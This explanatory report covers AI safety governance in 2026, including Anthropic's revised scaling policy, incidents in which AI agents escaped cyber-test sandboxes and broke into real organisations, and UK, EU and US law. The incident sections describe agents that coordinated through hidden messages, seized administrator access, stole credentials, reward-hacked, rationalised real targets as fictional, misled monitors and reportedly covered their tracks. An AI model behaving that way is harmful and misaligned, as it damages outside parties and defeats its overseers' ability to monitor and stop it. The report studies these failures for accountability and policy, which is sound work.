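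If Anthropic had waited for laboratory proof, it would still have been waiting in February 2026, because the trial's result was ambiguous. The precaution removed a detection lag of at least nine months if the danger was real, and was a mild false alarm if it was not. Anthropic called the safeguards' cost to the company "reasonable" but gave no figure, and it did not count the burden on biologists whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked. Trusted users can reduce that burden by applying for exemptions, which takes some paperwork.

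The safeguards did make misuse harder. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. An expert took ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of questions about biological misuse in the earlier model, and more than seven hours in the later one. AISI has still found such a jailbreak in every system it has tested, so activating safeguards reduces the number of people who can misuse a model but does not remove the danger.

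Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. It described its planned safeguards in October 2024, when it was already building them, and put them into use seven months later. Deciding to act while still uncertain would have helped little if the company had then needed seven months to build the classifiers. In the Gulf oil spill, engineers lacked this preparation and still had to build a cap after they had a better flow estimate.

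Acting while still uncertain shortened Anthropic's own delay but did little to make others respond sooner. Anthropic had hoped that when a threshold was crossed, it could present its evidence and call on other companies and governments to act. Saying that it could not rule out a danger gave them a reason to worry, but not the kind of proof that would justify a costly law. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

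### The pledge to pause

Safeguards are harder to build at higher thresholds. RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, and judged it "currently not possible" to meet. If a developer can neither rule out a danger nor build the safeguard, its remaining option is to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

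Anthropic dropped that general commitment in the version of 24 February 2026. It now promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations. The first is if Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

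Anthropic argues that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace of development, and those who stopped will lose their ability to do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

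Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer see any value in such promises. One of the people responsible for the change, who had expected some people to be upset, published a personal post on the day of the release, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of deception, but it also means that the original pledge was weakest in the situation where it would be hardest to keep.

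The change matters for response lag because it reverses the burden of proof on pausing. Doubt about a model's safety was a reason to stop under the old policy. Now Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, which is hard to get because they keep their unreleased models secret. Without that evidence, the policy does not require a delay, no matter how dangerous Anthropic believes its own model is.

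Automated AI research is likely to be the first test of this. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. METR estimated in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled compared with the period just before October 2025, whereas Anthropic's threshold uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress had already sped up after 2024, as Epoch AI's data suggest, the increase over Anthropic's baseline would be larger than METR's figure. Even a precise estimate that the pace had more than doubled would not by itself require Anthropic to slow down, because its commitment also depends on what its competitors are doing.

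## AI agents that reached real systems during tests, April to September 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own using tools such as a command line, escaped from several tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and broke into the systems of real organisations. Developers run such tests before releasing a model. They usually switch off the model's safeguards against misuse so that the result reflects its full ability, and run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have no route to the outside. Safety frameworks call for action once a test has shown a dangerous ability, but in these cases the damage happened during the tests, before anyone had a result to act on.

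### What AISI and the developers had expected

The closest official forecast concerned self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without being asked. AISI wrote in December 2025 that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" at this. On 11 simplified tasks, such as passing a financial company's identity checks, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves to a new machine and staying there. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI also saw no evidence yet of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate.

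The forecast was probably correct. The agents in the 2026 incidents stole credentials and ran code on other companies' servers, but the developers' accounts do not describe models copying themselves there. One Claude model tried several ways of getting money during its attack and failed, which fits AISI's warning that success on simplified tasks might not carry over to real ones. But an agent can do harm without copying itself, so the forecast gave no reason to think break-ins were unlikely.

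AISI's report came closer to what happened when it found that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages. On one simulated network, they increasingly reached the first of nine targets but rarely the second or third. This was a fair description of 2025 models, but it was out of date by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a different simulated attack.

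In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 assessed a broader risk, catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), and rated it "very low". It based this rating on experience with earlier models, tests of the new model's behaviour, and reasons to think the model could not undermine those tests. An early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic did not know this for at least six months.

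Neither company appears to have estimated the chance that an agent would attack outsiders during a test. OpenAI had checked its sandbox and relied on it. Anthropic later acknowledged that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". Hansen and Tickner argue that assessors usually treat unidentified risks as zero, and their point applies here because both companies monitored their evaluations less closely than some of their other work. OpenAI used programs to monitor models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests.

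### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require exploiting software flaws. An unreleased research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the attack that followed.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's personal blog.

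| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another in a shared software service and reached the internet through it | In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the messages and some unauthorised internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | A security alert went off, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
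| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service, then regained internet access after its repair | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, link its agents to the attack, and tell Hugging Face and the public |

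When Hugging Face announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models nine days after it began and disclosed the link the next day.

Counting from the break-in understates the response time. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The response lag was about three weeks if the first of these signals was the June alert, or seven to eight weeks if it was the May sighting. Most of this was decision lag. By 27 June, responders had traced the suspicious activity to the agents' message board, and stopping the evaluation then would have prevented the break-in two weeks later.

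The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They accidentally wiped it when they rebuilt the service, and the agents soon made another. As in the Challenger launch, people made a decision without a warning that their colleagues already had.

The test gave the agents a reason to search other companies' systems for answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents that searched already had the right answer, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do. Training had also encouraged such behaviour. In one run, agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing and exploiting their surroundings, and they did so more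 often as the run continued.

METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. These agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Axios reports that they also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including some that belonged to its security monitoring.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This was a favourable test, because OpenAI had improved the monitors after learning the details of the attack. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, so for the most severe alerts OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

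### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed a break-in.

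In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

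In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed, which led it to discover the break-in from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

On 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask, among other things, whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents, which its earlier reply had not fully answered. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident later that month.

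### Were the tests or the models at fault?

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The company had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had left a connection open, and neither company knew. The models did not need a clever exploit to reach the internet, and the instructions did not say which systems they could attack. Cyber tests often contain realistic details, so a model might reasonably mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

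By September Anthropic had come to see two faults in the models' behaviour: a tendency to explain away signs that the targets were real, and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It still thought that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original attack with altered information. When Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single results from the attack, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to identify a real system than the model had been during the attack.

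In July, Anthropic had also cited as a hopeful sign that the newest of the three models stopped once it recognised a real target. In most reruns the model carried on, which suggested that the earlier result was luck. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs, and explained that it had wanted to publish quickly. The July account therefore understated how far the models were at fault. The correction took several weeks, but waiting to publish anything until the analysis was complete would have kept other developers from checking their own tests.

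Some cases had causes other than misconfiguration. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. At OpenAI, the agents escaped the sandbox through previously unknown flaws in a service connected to it. Better isolation would have prevented some of the break-ins, but isolation will sometimes fail, and the outcome then depends on how the model behaves.

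In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so in about 30%, but only after writing that the environment was simulated. Because it was simulated, the figures may not predict what the models would do on the real internet.

### Slow to notice, quicker to tell

As far as the known dates allow, the table separates the detection lag from the time it took to tell others, which is part of the decision lag.

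| Event | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | Who was told, and when | What the developer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face and the public, 21 July | The ExploitGym tests, then some training |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | 24 July | Victims from 27 July, the public on 30 July | All cyber evaluations, then higher-risk training |
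| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | After the July review | The public, September | |
| Google's incident | May | | The public, September | |
| Agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | | The Australian government, 10 September | |
| Escape from an OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | The public, by 25 September | The affected run, then other work with its most capable models |

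Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its first three incidents. It then took three days to notify the victims and six to inform the public. OpenAI disclosed the attack one day after identifying it. Both companies therefore told others fairly quickly once they recognised what had happened. The Australian government learned 84 days after the event that an agent had reached a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. That figure includes both the time taken to notice the incident and the time taken to report it, so it doesn't show which was slow.

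Developers' routine checks led to few of these discoveries. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and Anthropic began looking for incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have detected the incidents. That seems fair for the checks in place at the time, since Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after testing.

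The many disclosures between July and September came after developers started looking for such incidents, and some of the incidents they found were months old. The disclosures therefore do not show a sudden rise in break-ins.

The evidence that responses also became faster is weaker. OpenAI disclosed the September escape within five days, compared with ten days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in. But an early count includes only incidents that came to light quickly. Another escape on 20 September that took as long to surface as the Medicare case would not have become public until 13 December.

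The new safeguards are a better reason to expect shorter delays. Anthropic now runs a program that blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. Its tests indicate that this live monitoring would have reliably caught the earlier behaviour. Separate monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written claim that everything was simulated misled them too.

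That weakness also limits what the searches can establish. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, calls the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning says some of the agents tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment by Claude, but the number of known incidents is still a lower bound.

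### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk changed after the break-ins. The summary of its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 briefly gave the risk as "low", but on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the text. The report on Opus 5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) relied on that rating and found no new cause for concern. The Opus 5 report is dated 24 July, the day Anthropic identified the three break-ins.

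The rating rose to "low" in a Risk Report of 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic kept it at "low" in its September report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing "our increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

The August rating was a small change. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's main argument still pointed to a very low risk, and the company chose "low" out of caution. The argument covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or corrupting its successors' training data. Breaking into an unrelated company to finish a test is not one of them. The incidents affected the rating mainly by weakening confidence in the evidence. Anthropic argued, in part, that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, but Mowshowitz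 objected that the company had failed to notice real break-ins for months.

Anthropic later judged that "very low" had understated the risk. Nobody can say by how much, because neither that label nor the later one came with a number, and the company was expressing doubt rather than reporting a newly measured danger.

Publishing the "low" rating a few months earlier would probably have changed little. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it raised the rating. It had stopped its cyber evaluations three weeks earlier, in response to the incidents. An estimate of the specific risk that agents might attack outsiders during tests would have been more useful, because it would have given both companies a reason to check connections beforehand and monitor every run. These steps would have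 been far less burdensome than a general pause. OpenAI already had monitors that it could have extended to the tests.

### Pauses in training

Anthropic had interrupted training over related problems before it knew of any break-in. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

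Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not go as far. The experiment supports a link between faulty training tasks and dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic does not claim that faulty tasks were the only cause of the real incidents.

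After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, and so had the cyber evaluations, under stricter rules. Testers must now confirm that a task can be solved, state which systems are off limits, and monitor each run as it happens.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reports. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes this pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.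 The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then extended the pause to other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. The escape did far less damage than the one in July but led to a broader halt, which suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to act on a warning before anyone was seriously harmed.

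### Investigations

Official inquiries could not have shortened the first delays because they began after the companies had disclosed the incidents. Axios reports that in the last week of August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Unlike a letter from a member of Congress, a subpoena can compel a company to hand over records. Casar asked Anthropic for its logs on 10 August and complained on 2 September that it had not released them and had not fully answered most of his questions. He also wanted to know whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July. If someone had, part of Anthropic's apparent detection lag was decision lag, as it was at OpenAI.

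METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic permits its employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. The investigators can therefore check when people at Anthropic first had reason to suspect a problem, which the transcripts of the attacks alone would not show.

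## From test result to law in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States

If a test shows that an AI model is dangerous, a government can ask the developer to hold it back, but what it can do if the developer refuses depends on the law. By December 2026 the European Commission could order a dangerous model off the market. British regulators had no such power, and the US federal government relied mainly on a voluntary accord. Testers can evaluate a model in a few weeks, but legislators have usually taken years to give anyone the power to act on the result.

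### Britain: tests without powers

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July included a similar commitment. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had still not introduced such a law by mid-October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by then.

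AISI tested models throughout this period without any right to receive them. Developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models for testing before release, but by May 2024 there were suggestions that some had not. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* called on the next government to name any developer that refused and to be ready to legislate. AISI has since tested many leading models, so voluntary access has often worked, but a developer that expects a damaging result has the strongest reason to refuse.

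The delay also burdened businesses. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker complained that the government had "stalled" and that companies therefore had to prepare for heavy rules without knowing whether any would come (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

After the break-ins by AI agents that summer, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the government on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what developers had to report (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the AI minister told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded this trend (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). AISI had estimated that doubling time in February. At that rate, the tasks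 would have become nearly three times as long by the time he reported it to Parliament.

Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also pointed to new security advice and a bill to protect essential services from cyberattack. He did not announce a bill on advanced AI models. In his view, existing good practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. That may be right, but the developers had not applied those measures to these tests, and no law required them to.

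A low estimate probably did not hold up legislation. The government had promised to legislate before AISI published either of its doubling times, and no bill followed the correction from eight months to about five. Most of the measures Narayan listed would also have made sense with a doubling time of eight months.

That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed an AI bill and a single independent oversight body that could impose sanctions, ITPro reports. It also wanted to ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

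### Ten gaps in the law

Byrne's committee held its first hearing three weeks later, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic testified that they had left over safety concerns, and representatives of four developers then responded, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November, 36 days after the hearing. It identifies ten gaps, and the table lists the most likely effect of closing each one.

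| Gap | Likely effect of closing it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm, and no risk thresholds | Settles in advance which results require action |
| No legal power to obtain access to models | Testers can start without the developer's consent |
| No independent check of safety claims | Outsiders can find an understated estimate |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Covers the period in which the 2026 break-ins happened |
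| No required safety evidence before release | The developer has to show that a model is safe enough |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Government and other developers learn of a danger sooner |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Action no longer depends on the developer's agreement |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Checks take place before anyone can download the model |
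| Inadequate liability and redress | Developers have a financial reason to look for dangers |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report warnings that managers have not passed on |

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI. A significant change in a system's abilities would trigger a new assessment. This requirement could have mattered for Claude Mythos Preview, whose second version did better in AISI's tests than a version released about a month earlier.

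Keeping AISI separate may encourage developers to share more, because its testers cannot punish them. Developers may become more guarded if AISI passes its findings to a regulator with the power to do so.

British law would also have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside UK jurisdiction. A British regulator could block a service in Britain, but it could not easily stop a training run in California or recall a Chinese model that people had already downloaded. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, though it says negotiations must not delay safeguards at home.

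The government normally has two months to reply to a select committee, so this reply is due by mid-January 2027. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, addressed some of the same problems sooner. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) sent him a letter, and he read parts of it to MPs the next day. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes passages in which AISI said it remained "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, without giving a date or probability.

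Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would try to agree a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he wanted international agreement on human control of AI, prompt reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of "bad actors". These aims overlap with several of the ten gaps, but the announcement contained no bill on advanced AI models. The cyber security bill requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours, but it applies to essential services, data centres and IT providers. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the G20 summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027. If cyber task lengths keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will have grown almost sixfold by then.

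Burnham changed his priorities one day after the letter, but he was also responding to a cyberattack that had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. He said the attackers had used AI tools, and told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who wrote that it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. It is therefore unclear how he would have responded to the letter alone.

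### The European Union: powers over models on the market

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission many of the powers that Byrne's committee wants for Britain. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

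The Commission can start by demanding documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to provide access. An independent scientific panel can also prompt an investigation by issuing an alert. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

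In early December 2026 these powers were only four months old, too new for anyone to know how fast the Commission would use them in an emergency. The Act also generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. An unreleased research model carried out most of July's attack on Hugging Face, so the Commission probably could not have stopped that test even if its powers had begun earlier. The British committee's proposed regulator could have stopped it if the test had taken place in Britain.

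Other parts of the Act have been delayed. "High-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit, were due to come under stricter rules in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the National Law Review, an amending law postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules would have applied. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were not ready.

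The monthly harm from this postponement may stay the same even as AI capabilities double. For example, an unfair hiring program can reject the same number of people each month whether or not newer models can work on longer tasks. A 16-month delay would then add 16 months of harm at roughly the same rate.

### The United States: an accord and state laws

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Agreeing on an accord is faster than passing a law, but a company that breaks this one faces no legal penalty. The Associated Press contrasts Burnham's call for international guardrails with Trump's position. Earlier in September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!)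 PRESIDENT".

Some states have gone further. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

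California's and New York's laws mainly help people find out about a danger. They do not require a state official to approve each model before its release. The laws apply to any developer within their scope, wherever it is based, so a few states can affect companies that serve the whole country.

### Slow laws and fast doublings

The table shows how long three laws took. Its last column shows how much longer the cyber tasks AI models can complete would become between a law's adoption and the date it starts to apply, if task length doubled every 4.7 months throughout.

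| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Start | Growth in task length while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | Nearly 50 times |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 6 times |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About 1.6 times |

AISI's trend began only in late 2024, so the EU figure is partly hypothetical. The comparison also makes legislation look slower than it needs to be in future, because a legislature has to create a power only once and a regulator can then use it on each new model. For the next dangerous model in Europe, the relevant delay is the time the Commission takes to investigate and decide, which could be weeks or months.

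That works only if the law still fits the technology. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by letting governments tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law. However, the EU did need a new law to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, and that law took about eight months from proposal to entry into force.

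### How much evidence should come first?

Researchers disagree about how governments should resolve the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They proposed four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

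- a classification of the ways AI could cause harm
- research on how much risk AI adds to what people can already do without it
- a classification of possible policies
- a plan that recommends policies for different circumstances

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that these milestones are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have reached them. Their main objection is that a high standard of evidence favours risks that are easy to study or that developers choose to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining how it arose. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's report in November 2026 raises a similar problem. A government that waits for public evidence may wait a long time if developers keep the best evidence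 private.

Casper and colleagues also point to industries that used calls for more evidence to delay rules. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" on tobacco. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues set these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress against California's SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. They add that *A Path* had seventeen authors, five of whom had ties to technology businesses that the article did not list. A later note on the article said that some authors had further affiliations, but did not name those affiliations.

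The similar wording does not show whether the evidence on AI is strong enough. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964, a year before the doctor's testimony, that smoking causes lung cancer. No evidence as conclusive exists for most of the catastrophic risks of AI, and people with no financial interest also ask for more. Not all AI companies resist regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in November 2026, including audits and independent evaluators. But large developers could benefit from rules that are expensive for smaller rivals, so their support for a rule does not show that it is good.

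Casper and colleagues also cite Challenger, which supports their argument less well than they suggest. They write that the shuttle's nine successful launches made the evidence look good until disaster struck, but NASA already had evidence of damaged seals and had accepted the danger. A lower standard of evidence might still have helped the engineers who argued against the launch.

Both groups want policy to help produce evidence about risk. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and another group of co-authors wrote that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that reveal risks, and set out 15 goals for such rules. They argue that requirements about how developers work, such as documenting tests, need less evidence to justify them than limits on what developers may do. If a government requires incident reports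 and few incidents occur, it has lost little and learned something about the risk. A ban on training larger models would do far more harm if the danger turned out to be small, and the groups still disagree about measures of this kind.

### The case for waiting

A government that acts early may regulate the wrong thing. The EU's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by how people would use them and contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during three years of negotiation. If the EU had passed the proposal within months, the law would have given it no powers over the models that now cause most concern.

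The computing threshold they chose may be another example. It counts only the calculations used in training, but AISI's later tests showed how much computing power during use also matters. Two models with the same training can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a well-funded user. The threshold is still a useful first filter because developers know the figure before they test anything, but it is a weaker measure of danger than it looked in 2023.

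Mistaken rules can also last, as the US limits on food irradiation did. Companies build their products around a rule, and officials who repeal it risk blame if something then goes wrong. Opponents of SB 1047 feared that a rule based on hypothetical dangers would weaken American companies against foreign competitors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check such an estimate against.

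These are good reasons to be careful with bans and detailed technical requirements, but weaker reasons against giving testers access to models or requiring developers to report break-ins. A government could drop those rules later with little harm and would learn from them in the meantime. Waiting can also be harder to reverse than adopting such rules, because a government cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model by passing a stronger law the following year.

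### Agreeing on the action in advance

An if-then commitment lets people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree on what to do if it does. AI companies' safety frameworks work this way, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says researchers first proposed the idea with governments in mind. A government's version needs a testable condition, an action, and a body with the legal power, money and skills to carry it out. For example, if AISI finds that a model can take over a well-defended company network, a regulator could delay the model's release until hospitals and power companies have installed particular protections.

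The condition has to leave time for the action, as a developer's safety buffer does. If the protections take a year to put in place and the relevant ability doubles every 4.7 months, the government must start when a model reaches about one sixth of the dangerous level. A sceptic who accepts the final threshold may still reject action at a sixth of it, so agreeing on the threshold only partly settles the dispute about evidence.

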